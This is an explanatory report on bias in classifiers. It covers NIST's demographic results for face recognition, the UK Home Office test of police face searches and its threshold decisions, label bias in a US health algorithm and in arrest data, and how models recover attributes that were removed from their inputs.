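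Where there is a threshold, NIST advises operators to set it so that even the group with the highest false positive rate stays within the limit. In the bell-curve example, this would mean raising the threshold by one standard deviation, which would lower Group 2's rate to 1 in 32,000 and Group 1's to about 1 in 3.5 million. The software would also miss more true matches in both groups.

### Do the most accurate algorithms close the gap?

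Vendors reply that critics rely on old or mediocre software, and that the best algorithms have little or no gap. The 2019 study supports this reply. Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false positives between groups for some search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia and one from the Japanese company NEC. The NEC algorithm was, on many measures, the most accurate they had tested. NIST said that the most equitable search algorithms "also rank among the most accurate".

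In 2022, Idemia announced that one of its verification algorithms had near-identical false match rates across groups and came fourth for accuracy in several of NIST's categories, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports first place in most of the scenarios in NIST's latest search test, including a search of 12 million people, and "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives. The company is describing its own results, but they fit what NIST found in 2019, and high accuracy is clearly compatible with similar error rates across groups.

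Greater accuracy almost automatically narrows the gap between groups in false negatives. The algorithms in the 2019 study missed from under 0.5% to over 10% of true matches. If an algorithm misses 0.5% overall, a group that makes up a quarter of the test cannot have a miss rate above 2%. The same limit applies to false positives, but it is less reassuring there, because even a tiny error rate per pair of photos can make a false match likely in a search of millions.

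The rankings also give developers little reason to equalize false positive rates across groups. NIST's main verification rankings compare algorithms by how many true matches they miss at a fixed overall false match rate. An algorithm can therefore rise in the rankings without any change in which groups its false matches fall on. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a main incentive for developers in NIST's tests was to reduce overall false negatives, and said they planned to start reporting results in a way that would encourage equal false positive rates.

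NIST now publishes results by demographic group. For verification, *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. It lists each algorithm's best and worst false match rates and the ratio between them. For searches, NIST reports results for men and women from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia.

In search tests, the gaps between groups vary widely. In one example from NIST's December 2025 guide, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave them more chances of a false match, but the rate was still about 60 times as high after allowing for this. In another example, the rate for West African women was 19 times that for Eastern European women, even though the database contained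 fewer West African women. For one algorithm, however, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

The guide's summary says that leading algorithms are very accurate but "generally distribute errors unevenly across demographics". It adds that some developers have addressed the problem since 2019, and that some algorithms are insensitive to demographic differences. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026), which covers the results from September, reports that gaps also remain in verification. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* listed Innovatrics, whose algorithm had the large gaps that Grother showed, among the companies with the most accurate submissions, though not necessarily for the same version.

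The vendors are right that a buyer can find an accurate algorithm with small gaps between groups, but high accuracy does not guarantee small gaps. A buyer who looks only at the accuracy ranking could end up with an algorithm that has large ones.

### Training data, photographs and use

Training data is the most common explanation for the gaps in false positives. The Chinese algorithms are the main evidence, since their developers probably trained them on more East Asian faces. The 2019 study did not examine causes, and Grother called its results only "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might help. By 2025, NIST attributed the differences both to a lack of diverse training data and to developers not training their algorithms to equalize false positive rates. The second cause suggests that adding more faces from a group may not be enough, which agrees with the mixed results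 of rebalancing training data for other classifiers.

Photo quality matters more for false negatives. NIST's examples are lighting that underexposes dark skin and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or very short person. Photo quality probably explains why the results for Black people in the mugshots differed so much from those for people born in Africa and the Caribbean in the border photos. The police took the mugshots with a setup designed to produce good images across races. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of photo quality.

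Some critics say NIST's photos are too good to predict how the software performs on the street. NIST agrees that it can't test every kind of bad photo, but replies that the gaps in false positives occur even with excellent ones. Worse photos might widen or narrow those gaps, depending on the algorithm. They can also cause false matches. Grother showed that a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels could get a high similarity score when compared with a different person's face.

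The number of false matches in a group also depends on how often operators scan its members. If two groups have the same false positive rate but a store scans one of them ten times as often, that group will have ten times as many false matches. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and US regulators found that the system produced thousands of false matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes the harm partly to Rite Aid's decision to use the system mainly in disproportionately non-white areas, and partly to poor photos and badly trained staff. It also describes how police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after software matched him to a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face.

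## What did a group-by-group test of a UK police face search show?

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera still, they can search for the face in the Police National Database. It holds about 19 million custody photos, which police take of people they detain. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month using Cognitec's software, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales. The Home Office commissioned the UK's National Physical Laboratory to test how well the software worked for different groups.

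### How the laboratory tested the software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers. Some were police cadets under 18, and the rest came from agencies for actors and extras. The volunteers included 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people. "Asian" here mostly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background, whereas NIST's results concerned East Asians. The photos included custody-style portraits, selfies, and smartphone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors.

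The laboratory used a database of about 180,000 real custody photos from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and the three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches with a custody-style photo of the volunteer added to the database, and another 3,914 with no photo of the volunteer, so that any match was false.

The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. In two of the other three it ranked that person second, and in the third it could not process the photo. With so few failures, the software could not have done much worse for one group than for another.

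That result covers only searches for people who were in the database. The laboratory ran those searches without a threshold, and at that setting every search for someone who isn't in the database returns false candidates.

### How the errors changed with the threshold

The laboratory measured both kinds of error at several thresholds. In the table, the false positive columns cover searches for people who were not in the database, and the last two columns cover searches for people who were in it.

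| Group | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | Right person found at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| Asian people | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black people | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| White people | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
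| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software gave the right result in about 98% of searches across both sets. Its false positive rate was 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people. Almost all of the false positives for Black volunteers came from searches with photos of women. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and below the overall average for Black men. The false positive rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

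The 9.9% for Black women is almost 100 times the 0.1% for white women, but that ratio is very uncertain. If the searches were spread evenly across the volunteers, about 1,600 of them used photos of white people, and at a rate of 0.04%, probably only one of those produced an error. One or two more errors would have changed the ratio greatly. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers, and its standard error of 2.6 percentage points implies a plausible range of roughly 5% to 15%. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gap between white people and the other two groups, since it would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests.

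Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced the gap between Black and white women in how often a search produced a false candidate from about 57 percentage points to 10, but increased the ratio from about 5 to about 100. Someone could therefore cite the same table to argue that a higher threshold makes the search fairer or less fair. The gap is the better guide to harm here because it measures how many extra searches produce a false candidate, and by that measure the higher threshold was much fairer.

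At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives in any group, but the software missed more of the people it should have found. It found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people. Black men, who had few false positives at 0.8, had the most misses at 0.9. A threshold of 0.85 largely avoided both problems. The software found the right person 97.4% of the time, and its false positive rate was 0.2% overall and 1.2% for Black women. The remaining gaps in false positives were too small for the laboratory to distinguish from chance.

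### Who appears on the list by mistake

In a police search, a false positive directly affects someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, but some don't, so the rates in the table don't directly measure each group's risk of being listed by mistake.

The laboratory therefore counted who appeared at the top of the lists. With a threshold of 0.7 and equal numbers of searches for each combination of sex and ethnic group, Black women made up 37% of the false top candidates and white men 4%. When it reweighted the searches to match the people police arrest in England and Wales, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%.

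The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the choice of whose photos to search can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But reweighting the searches to match arrest figures did not remove the bias. Black women were about 1% of those arrested and white men 69%, but Black women's share of the false candidates was still about nine times their share of arrests. These proportions would differ in practice because the test database, unlike the real one, contained equal numbers from each group.

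### The higher threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across forces. The council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the change reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

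Those percentages count all possible matches, right or wrong, so they don't show how many correct leads the police lost, which one would need to know to judge whether the reversal was reasonable. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.9 kept about 92% of the correct matches. If the same had been true of police photos, most of the lost results would have been false. But a blurred still from a security camera usually resembles a custody photo less closely than a clear portrait does, so the higher threshold probably removed many correct matches too.

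The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office's summary gives a clue, because it says the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that happened only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rate was at least 2.7% overall and about 10% or more for Black women.

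Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told the journalists that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police could reply that a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified, which is more than an inconvenience. That is a reasonable argument for a lower threshold if officers reliably reject the false candidates.

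### The official defense and the regulator's response

The Home Office's defense depends on those officers. It says police treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the result, and both must look for other evidence before acting on it. The Home Office says these safeguards were in place before the test, and that police have since reissued the training and guidance. It says the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances". As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

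The laboratory tested only the software, so its results can't show how many false candidates human reviewers catch, or whether they catch them equally well for every group. The reviewers' task is difficult because the software gives them the most similar-looking strangers it can find among millions of photos.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data in the UK, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about a year after ministers did. A government account in Parallel Parliament's *Police* says that ministers first heard of it in October 2024 and that the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact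 with the Home Office and police. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the regulator called on police forces to follow its recommendations on managing data when using face recognition.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm from Idemia, the French company whose software did well in NIST's tests. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and photos and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Idemia's software uses a different scoring scale, on which the lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a false match was 3,051. Any threshold between these scores gave perfect results for every group.

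Gaps reappeared outside that range. At a threshold that produced false positives in 5% of searches overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the laboratory could not rule out chance as the cause of the differences by race and sex. At a much higher threshold, which found 95% of the people in the database, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference. The new algorithm still appears much better than the old one. When its overall false positive rate was 2.0%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. When the old algorithm's overall rate was 2.7%, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women.

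One reason the perfect result may not carry over to police work is photo quality. The test photos were generally sharp and well posed, and the laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality, so police may need a different threshold. If poor photos push many correct matches below the ideal range, police will have to choose between more leads and fewer false candidates, as they did in 2024.

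The second is the size of the database, since the real one contains more than 100 times as many photos as the test database. NIST's formula for searches implies that a false positive rate of 0.1% against 180,000 photos becomes about 10% against 19 million, if the threshold and the mix of people stay the same and the software doesn't adjust its scores for database size. The test included only about 590 searches with photos of Black women who were not in the database, too few to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

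In December 2025, the Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in operation in early 2026 and expected police to start using it that year. It is unclear whether they have.

### What inspectors found in 2026

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine how forces use these searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), written by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarizes the main findings, which the inspectorate published in November 2026. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The earlier police documents gave a much lower figure of 56%, though the two may not be directly comparable. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests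 that they were examining the old software.

The findings weaken the argument that human review makes the bias harmless. Officers sometimes relied on a possible match without making enough other checks. Forces also didn't always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The missing records make it harder to establish how many people false matches have harmed, so it is less reassuring that forces had reported no wrongful arrests. Some forces had also kept custody photos they should have deleted, which exposed the people in them to false matches.

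Two weeks before CaraComp's summary appeared, the government announced plans to change the law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use face recognition. It also proposes a new independent body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards.

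## What if the labels used to measure accuracy are themselves biased?

When the National Physical Laboratory tested the police software, it knew who every volunteer was, so it could tell whether a match was right. Many classifiers predict something harder to observe, such as whether a patient needs extra care or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Their developers substitute a recorded outcome, such as the cost of the patient's treatment or whether police arrest the defendant again. Accuracy then measures how often the classifier's predictions match the record. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term "label bias" for systematic error in measuring the outcome that matters. Label bias becomes a fairness problem when the error is larger for some groups than for others.

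### A perfect score on faulty records

Suppose an employer has records on 200 past applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and 50 people in each group were qualified. The employer's assessors judged everyone in Group 1 correctly. In Group 2, they wrongly marked 10 of the 50 qualified people (20%) as unqualified, perhaps because they gave no credit for foreign degrees. One classifier reproduces the assessors' records exactly, and another correctly identifies who was qualified.

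| | Matches the records | Right about everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measured against the records | 100% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 100% |
| Qualified people refused in Group 1 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Qualified people refused in Group 2 | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

An employer who chooses by measured accuracy will pick the classifier that rejects a fifth of Group 2's qualified applicants. Testing on more applicants wouldn't help if the same assessors judged them.

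Real classifiers rarely match their labels perfectly, but they can still learn the errors. Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data and left the test data alone. The models did not use the protected attribute. In census data on income, the gap between men and women in true positive rates grew from 8 to 21 percentage points, and in chest X-rays it grew from 1 to 9. The increase was statistically significant in four of the eight cases. In the two datasets whose other inputs revealed least about group membership, the gap did not change significantly even when the researchers changed all of the group's positive labels. A model that can't tell the groups apart spreads the damage over both. (Many models can tell them apart, because other inputs often reveal an attribute that the developer has removed.)

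### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm for choosing these patients. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

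The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the program and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

Black patients were sicker than white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. At the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm still looked fair when judged by cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, for example, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

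Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less in medical costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients may all contribute. A correct forecast of spending includes this difference, so predicting cost more accurately would not have removed the bias.

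To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which nobody knows when choosing them, so it shows the size of the disparity rather than what a better model could achieve.

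To test the effect of changing the label, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they trained three models in the same way, without race as an input, to predict different outcomes. One outcome was "avoidable" costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of avoidable costs in top 3% | Share of chronic conditions in top 3% |
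|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. But the two models were almost equally good at finding patients with avoidable costs, so a developer who compared them only on that measure would have had little reason to prefer either.

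Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that randomly enrolled patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, while the model still excluded race.

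Avoidable cost would be a better label than the manufacturer's original one even for saving money, which was one of the program's aims. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programs work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase some other costs. A count of chronic conditions may also be a biased label, because people usually have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the study understates how much sicker they were.

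### Later work on the finding

The pattern extends beyond one hospital. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) found that, among the tenth of patients with the highest spending in a nationally representative US survey, Black patients were in worse health. Models trained to predict high spending reproduced the disparity.

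In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024), Auerbach, Liang and colleagues used the hospital data to examine whether reducing the disparity required sacrificing accuracy. They measured accuracy by how many chronic conditions the selected patients had in the following year, and unfairness by the gap between Black and white patients in that number. In one test, an alternative model raised the average number of conditions from 6.33 to 7.44 for selected Black patients and from 5.14 to 7.35 for selected white patients, shrinking the gap from 1.19 to 0.09. Across their tests, they found strong evidence that the hospital could cut the gap by as much as 64% without losing accuracy for either group.

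When they instead measured accuracy by the selected patients' costs, they could not show that such an improvement was possible. This may be partly because they had trained their alternative models to predict health. Still, someone who looked only at cost could have concluded that fairness conflicted with accuracy, even though better predictions of illness would have improved both.

Label bias also means that adding inputs can make a model worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the program.

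An example about policing illustrates the general mechanism. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If neighborhood has little to do with how often people offend, the person in the heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes there to be arrested the same number of times. But police are more likely to arrest that person again. Adding neighborhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime.

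### Missing outcomes

Sometimes the records are correct but cover only some people. A lender learns who repays only among the applicants it lends to, and a court learns who behaves on bail only among the defendants it releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The invented lender saw 93% of its 700 approved applicants repay, but its true accuracy was 85%. Without knowing whether the 300 people it refused would have repaid, it could only narrow its accuracy to between 65% (if all would have) and 95% (if none would have).

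The missing outcomes can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose the lender's applicants divide as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 325 | 325 |
| Approved and defaulted | 25 | 25 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 20 | 80 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 130 | 70 |
| Accuracy among approved applicants | 93% | 93% |
| True accuracy | 91% | 79% |
| False negative rate | 6% | 20% |

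The lender can fill in only the first two rows, where the groups are identical. It cannot calculate the false negative rate, because every false negative is someone it refused.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy calculated from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) similarly warns that fairness guarantees for approved borrowers may not hold for all applicants, especially if past approvals were biased.

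Lenders often respond with "reject inference", which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved if they had been approved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions, and adds that most methods for building fair classifiers don't address selective labels. The estimates depend on assumptions that may be wrong. If loan officers refused people for reasons missing from the data, approved applicants with similar inputs may be a poor guide to how those people would have behaved.

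Liu and colleagues show how to test whether a classifier could become more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in selection rates. Missing outcomes don't always prevent a conclusion, because sometimes one alternative classifier is better whatever those outcomes turn out to be.

### Arrests and offenses

Courts use risk scores to estimate whether someone will offend again, but the labels usually record arrests. Some offenders are never caught, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. There is ample evidence that arrest records exaggerate how often Black people commit drug and traffic offenses, where police have a lot of discretion, but the direction of the bias can differ for other crimes.

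*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender. The gap was large for robbery (36% and 19%) but small for rape (27% and 25%).

Much of the difference came from where the crimes took place. For simple assaults, the arrest rate was 26% in Memphis, where 89% of offenders were Black, and 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% of offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. A model trained on these arrests could therefore underestimate the risk of violence in places where police solve few crimes. The data exclude unreported crimes, so they can't show the full gap between offending and arrest.

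### Equal error rates on the same labels

Requiring equal error rates doesn't solve the problem if the auditor calculates them from the same records. In the employer example, the classifier that matches the records appears to make no mistakes in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. The classifier that is right about everyone appears to make 10 false positives among the 60 people in Group 2 whom the assessors marked as unqualified. Its measured false positive rate is 17% for Group 2 and zero for Group 1, so an auditor would fail it and pass the classifier that refuses qualified people.

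Calibration by group has the same weakness, since the health algorithm was roughly calibrated by race when cost was the label. Hardt and colleagues' argument that a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory also holds only if the labels record the actual outcome. Selection rates avoid this problem because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, they don't depend on labels. In the employer example, they would show that the first classifier accepts 50% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2, but not whether Group 2 had fewer qualified people or worse assessors.

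Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) studied two criminal justice datasets in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* and found that even small biases in the labels could call a fairness audit's conclusions into question.

### When labels are reliable, and how to check them

The objection is weak when someone can verify the outcome independently. For example, a tester who recruits volunteers knows whether two photos show the same person, so biased labels are unlikely to explain the gaps that the National Physical Laboratory found.

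Whether a label is biased also depends on what the classifier is for. An insurer that only wants to forecast its spending should predict cost, and the health algorithm showed little racial bias in doing that. Missed payments are close to what a lender cares about, although credit records can be noisy inputs and the data still omit refused applicants. Not every label error causes this kind of harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random error, extra inputs generally still improve predictions of the true outcome.

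Researchers can check a suspect label by comparing it with something measured separately, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood pressure and laboratory tests. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) used deaths and long hospital stays to check a label meaning that an X-ray showed no problem. Among patients with the same predicted chance of a clear X-ray, long stays were more common in some age groups. The researchers couldn't tell whether the labels were biased or whether hospitals care for people of different ages differently.

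If the true outcome is expensive to measure, a developer can measure it for a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that data on 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased of three labels in the health case. A lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay.

Where no better measurement exists, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova recommend a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the results under different assumptions about how many labels are wrong in each group. Ceccon and colleagues propose checking whether a model separates positive from negative cases less well in one group, which would be a warning sign and requires no outside data. But this check would miss the employer's problem, because a classifier that matches the records separates the recorded cases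 perfectly in both groups.

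## How does a model recover an attribute that has been removed?

A model trained on biased records can reproduce the bias without receiving the protected attribute, because its other inputs often reveal who belongs to which group. For example, an address in a segregated city is a strong clue to race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the researchers Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who call such cases "redundant encodings", meaning that other data also encode group membership. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favors any input that helps predict the label, and an input can help simply because it reveals the group.

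### How much of a gap survives

Suppose a lender has records on two equally large groups of past applicants. It approved 80% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2, and group membership alone explains the difference. In Group 1, 90% live in the north of the city and 10% in the south. These proportions are reversed in Group 2. A developer deletes group membership from the records and trains a model to predict approval from the area alone.

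The best prediction for each area is the past approval rate there:

North: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

South: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%

The average prediction for each group is then:

Group 1: 0.9 × 76% + 0.1 × 44% = 72.8%

Group 2: 0.1 × 76% + 0.9 × 44% = 47.2%

The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 25.6, or 64% of its original size. It falls from 40 to 32 because each area contains people from both groups, and from 32 to 25.6 because each group has members in both areas.

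For any set of inputs, the share of the original gap that survives depends on how well those inputs predict group membership. Let *d* be the original gap in approval rates, and let *q* be the probability that a person belongs to Group 1, given their inputs. Since only the group affects approval, the best prediction for that person is Group 2's approval rate of 40% plus *dq*. The gap in average predictions is therefore *d* times the gap in average *q*, so the gap in average *q* is the share that survives.

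Let *π* be Group 1's share of the population, which is also the average of *q*. Among people with a given *q*, a share *q* belongs to Group 1, so the average of *q* within Group 1 is E[*q*²]/*π*. By the same reasoning, the average within Group 2 is (*π* − E[*q*²])/(1 − *π*). Subtracting one from the other gives

surviving share = (E[*q*²] − *π*²) / (*π*(1 − *π*)) = Var(*q*) / Var(*A*)

This is the share of the variance in group membership that the inputs explain. In the example, *q* is 0.9 in the north and 0.1 in the south, so its variance is 0.16. The variance of *A* is 0.25, so the share is 0.16/0.25, or 64%.

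The rule applies to average predictions, and a threshold can make the gap in decisions much larger. If the lender approves everyone whose prediction is above 50%, it approves every applicant in the north and refuses every applicant in the south. It then approves 90% of Group 1 and 10% of Group 2, a gap of 80 points, which is twice the gap in the past decisions.

### Many weak proxies

A model can also recover an attribute from many inputs that each reveal very little. Suppose an application form has 21 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each matches the applicant's group 60% of the time. One such answer explains only 4% of the variance in group membership, so by itself it would preserve 1.6 points of a 40-point gap. If the answers are independent within each group, a majority vote identifies the group correctly whenever at least 11 of the 21 match:

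Σ C(21, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(21 − *k*), summed from *k* = 11 to 21, ≈ 83%

A model using this vote would preserve about 17 of the 40 points. Real inputs usually overlap, so each additional one adds less information than it does here.

*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) compared 844 Black patients in US intensive care units with 844 white patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The two groups' vital signs barely differed. A typical heart rate, for instance, was 87 beats per minute for Black patients and 84 for white patients. Yet a flexible model predicted recorded race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random person outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler model reached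 only 0.61 with the same inputs, so how well race can be predicted from vital signs depends partly on the model.

Much of the information came from pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen through the skin. Skin color can affect their readings. Models that combined these readings with heart and breathing rates reached an AUC of 0.72. When the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with measurements from a tube in an artery, the AUC fell to 0.60.

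In standard research datasets, the other inputs often reveal a lot about a removed attribute, though how much varies by dataset. Ceccon and colleagues predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 from census data on income and 0.998 from chest X-rays. Race was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.69 in data on criminal defendants and 0.68 in data on employment.

### Deleting the proxies as well

Deleting the strongest proxies too can work if a developer removes enough of them. Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the input most correlated with the protected attribute, until a classifier could predict the attribute no better than chance. As the remaining proxies became weaker, biased labels had less effect on the gap between groups.

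But when proxies are weak, the developer may have to delete many of them. If they delete 10 of the 21 questions, a majority vote of the remaining 11 still predicts the attribute correctly about 75% of the time. Checking inputs one at a time can also miss combinations that reveal the attribute. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that the language people speak at home is much better evidence of whether they are immigrants when combined with the country they live in.

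Deleting a proxy may also discard information that the lender has a good reason to use. The length of someone's credit history helps predict repayment, but a very long history reveals that the person is old. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) suggests trimming the longest histories instead of deleting the input, and also develops an automatic way to adjust proxies. Sharma works at the online lender Upstart but writes in a personal capacity. In census data from California, education helped predict income, but the lowest levels partly revealed race. Deleting education reduced the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Three adjusted versions of the education input revealed less about race and avoided between 51% and 89% of that loss.

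Making a classifier fairer to a protected group does not always require making its decisions less accurate. For example, a better model than the US hospital algorithm that predicted cost could select sicker patients of both races while narrowing the gap between them. Barocas and Selbst therefore go too far when they say that making all decisions less accurate is the only way to avoid systematically disadvantaging a protected group.

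Sometimes a model needs the proxy in order to remove its influence. Suppose homes are worth $50,000 more in the north simply because of their location. If the developer deletes the area but keeps home values, the area still affects the predictions. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, show how a linear model can subtract the effect instead. If *X* is the home value, *P* is 1 in the north and 0 in the south, and *β* is the $50,000 effect, the model uses

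*X* − *βP*

The correction requires the area as an input, so it can't be made if the area is deleted. It also requires a good estimate of how much the area itself raises home values, which a simple comparison of northern and southern homes may not provide.

### Recovering an attribute, using it and using it wrongly

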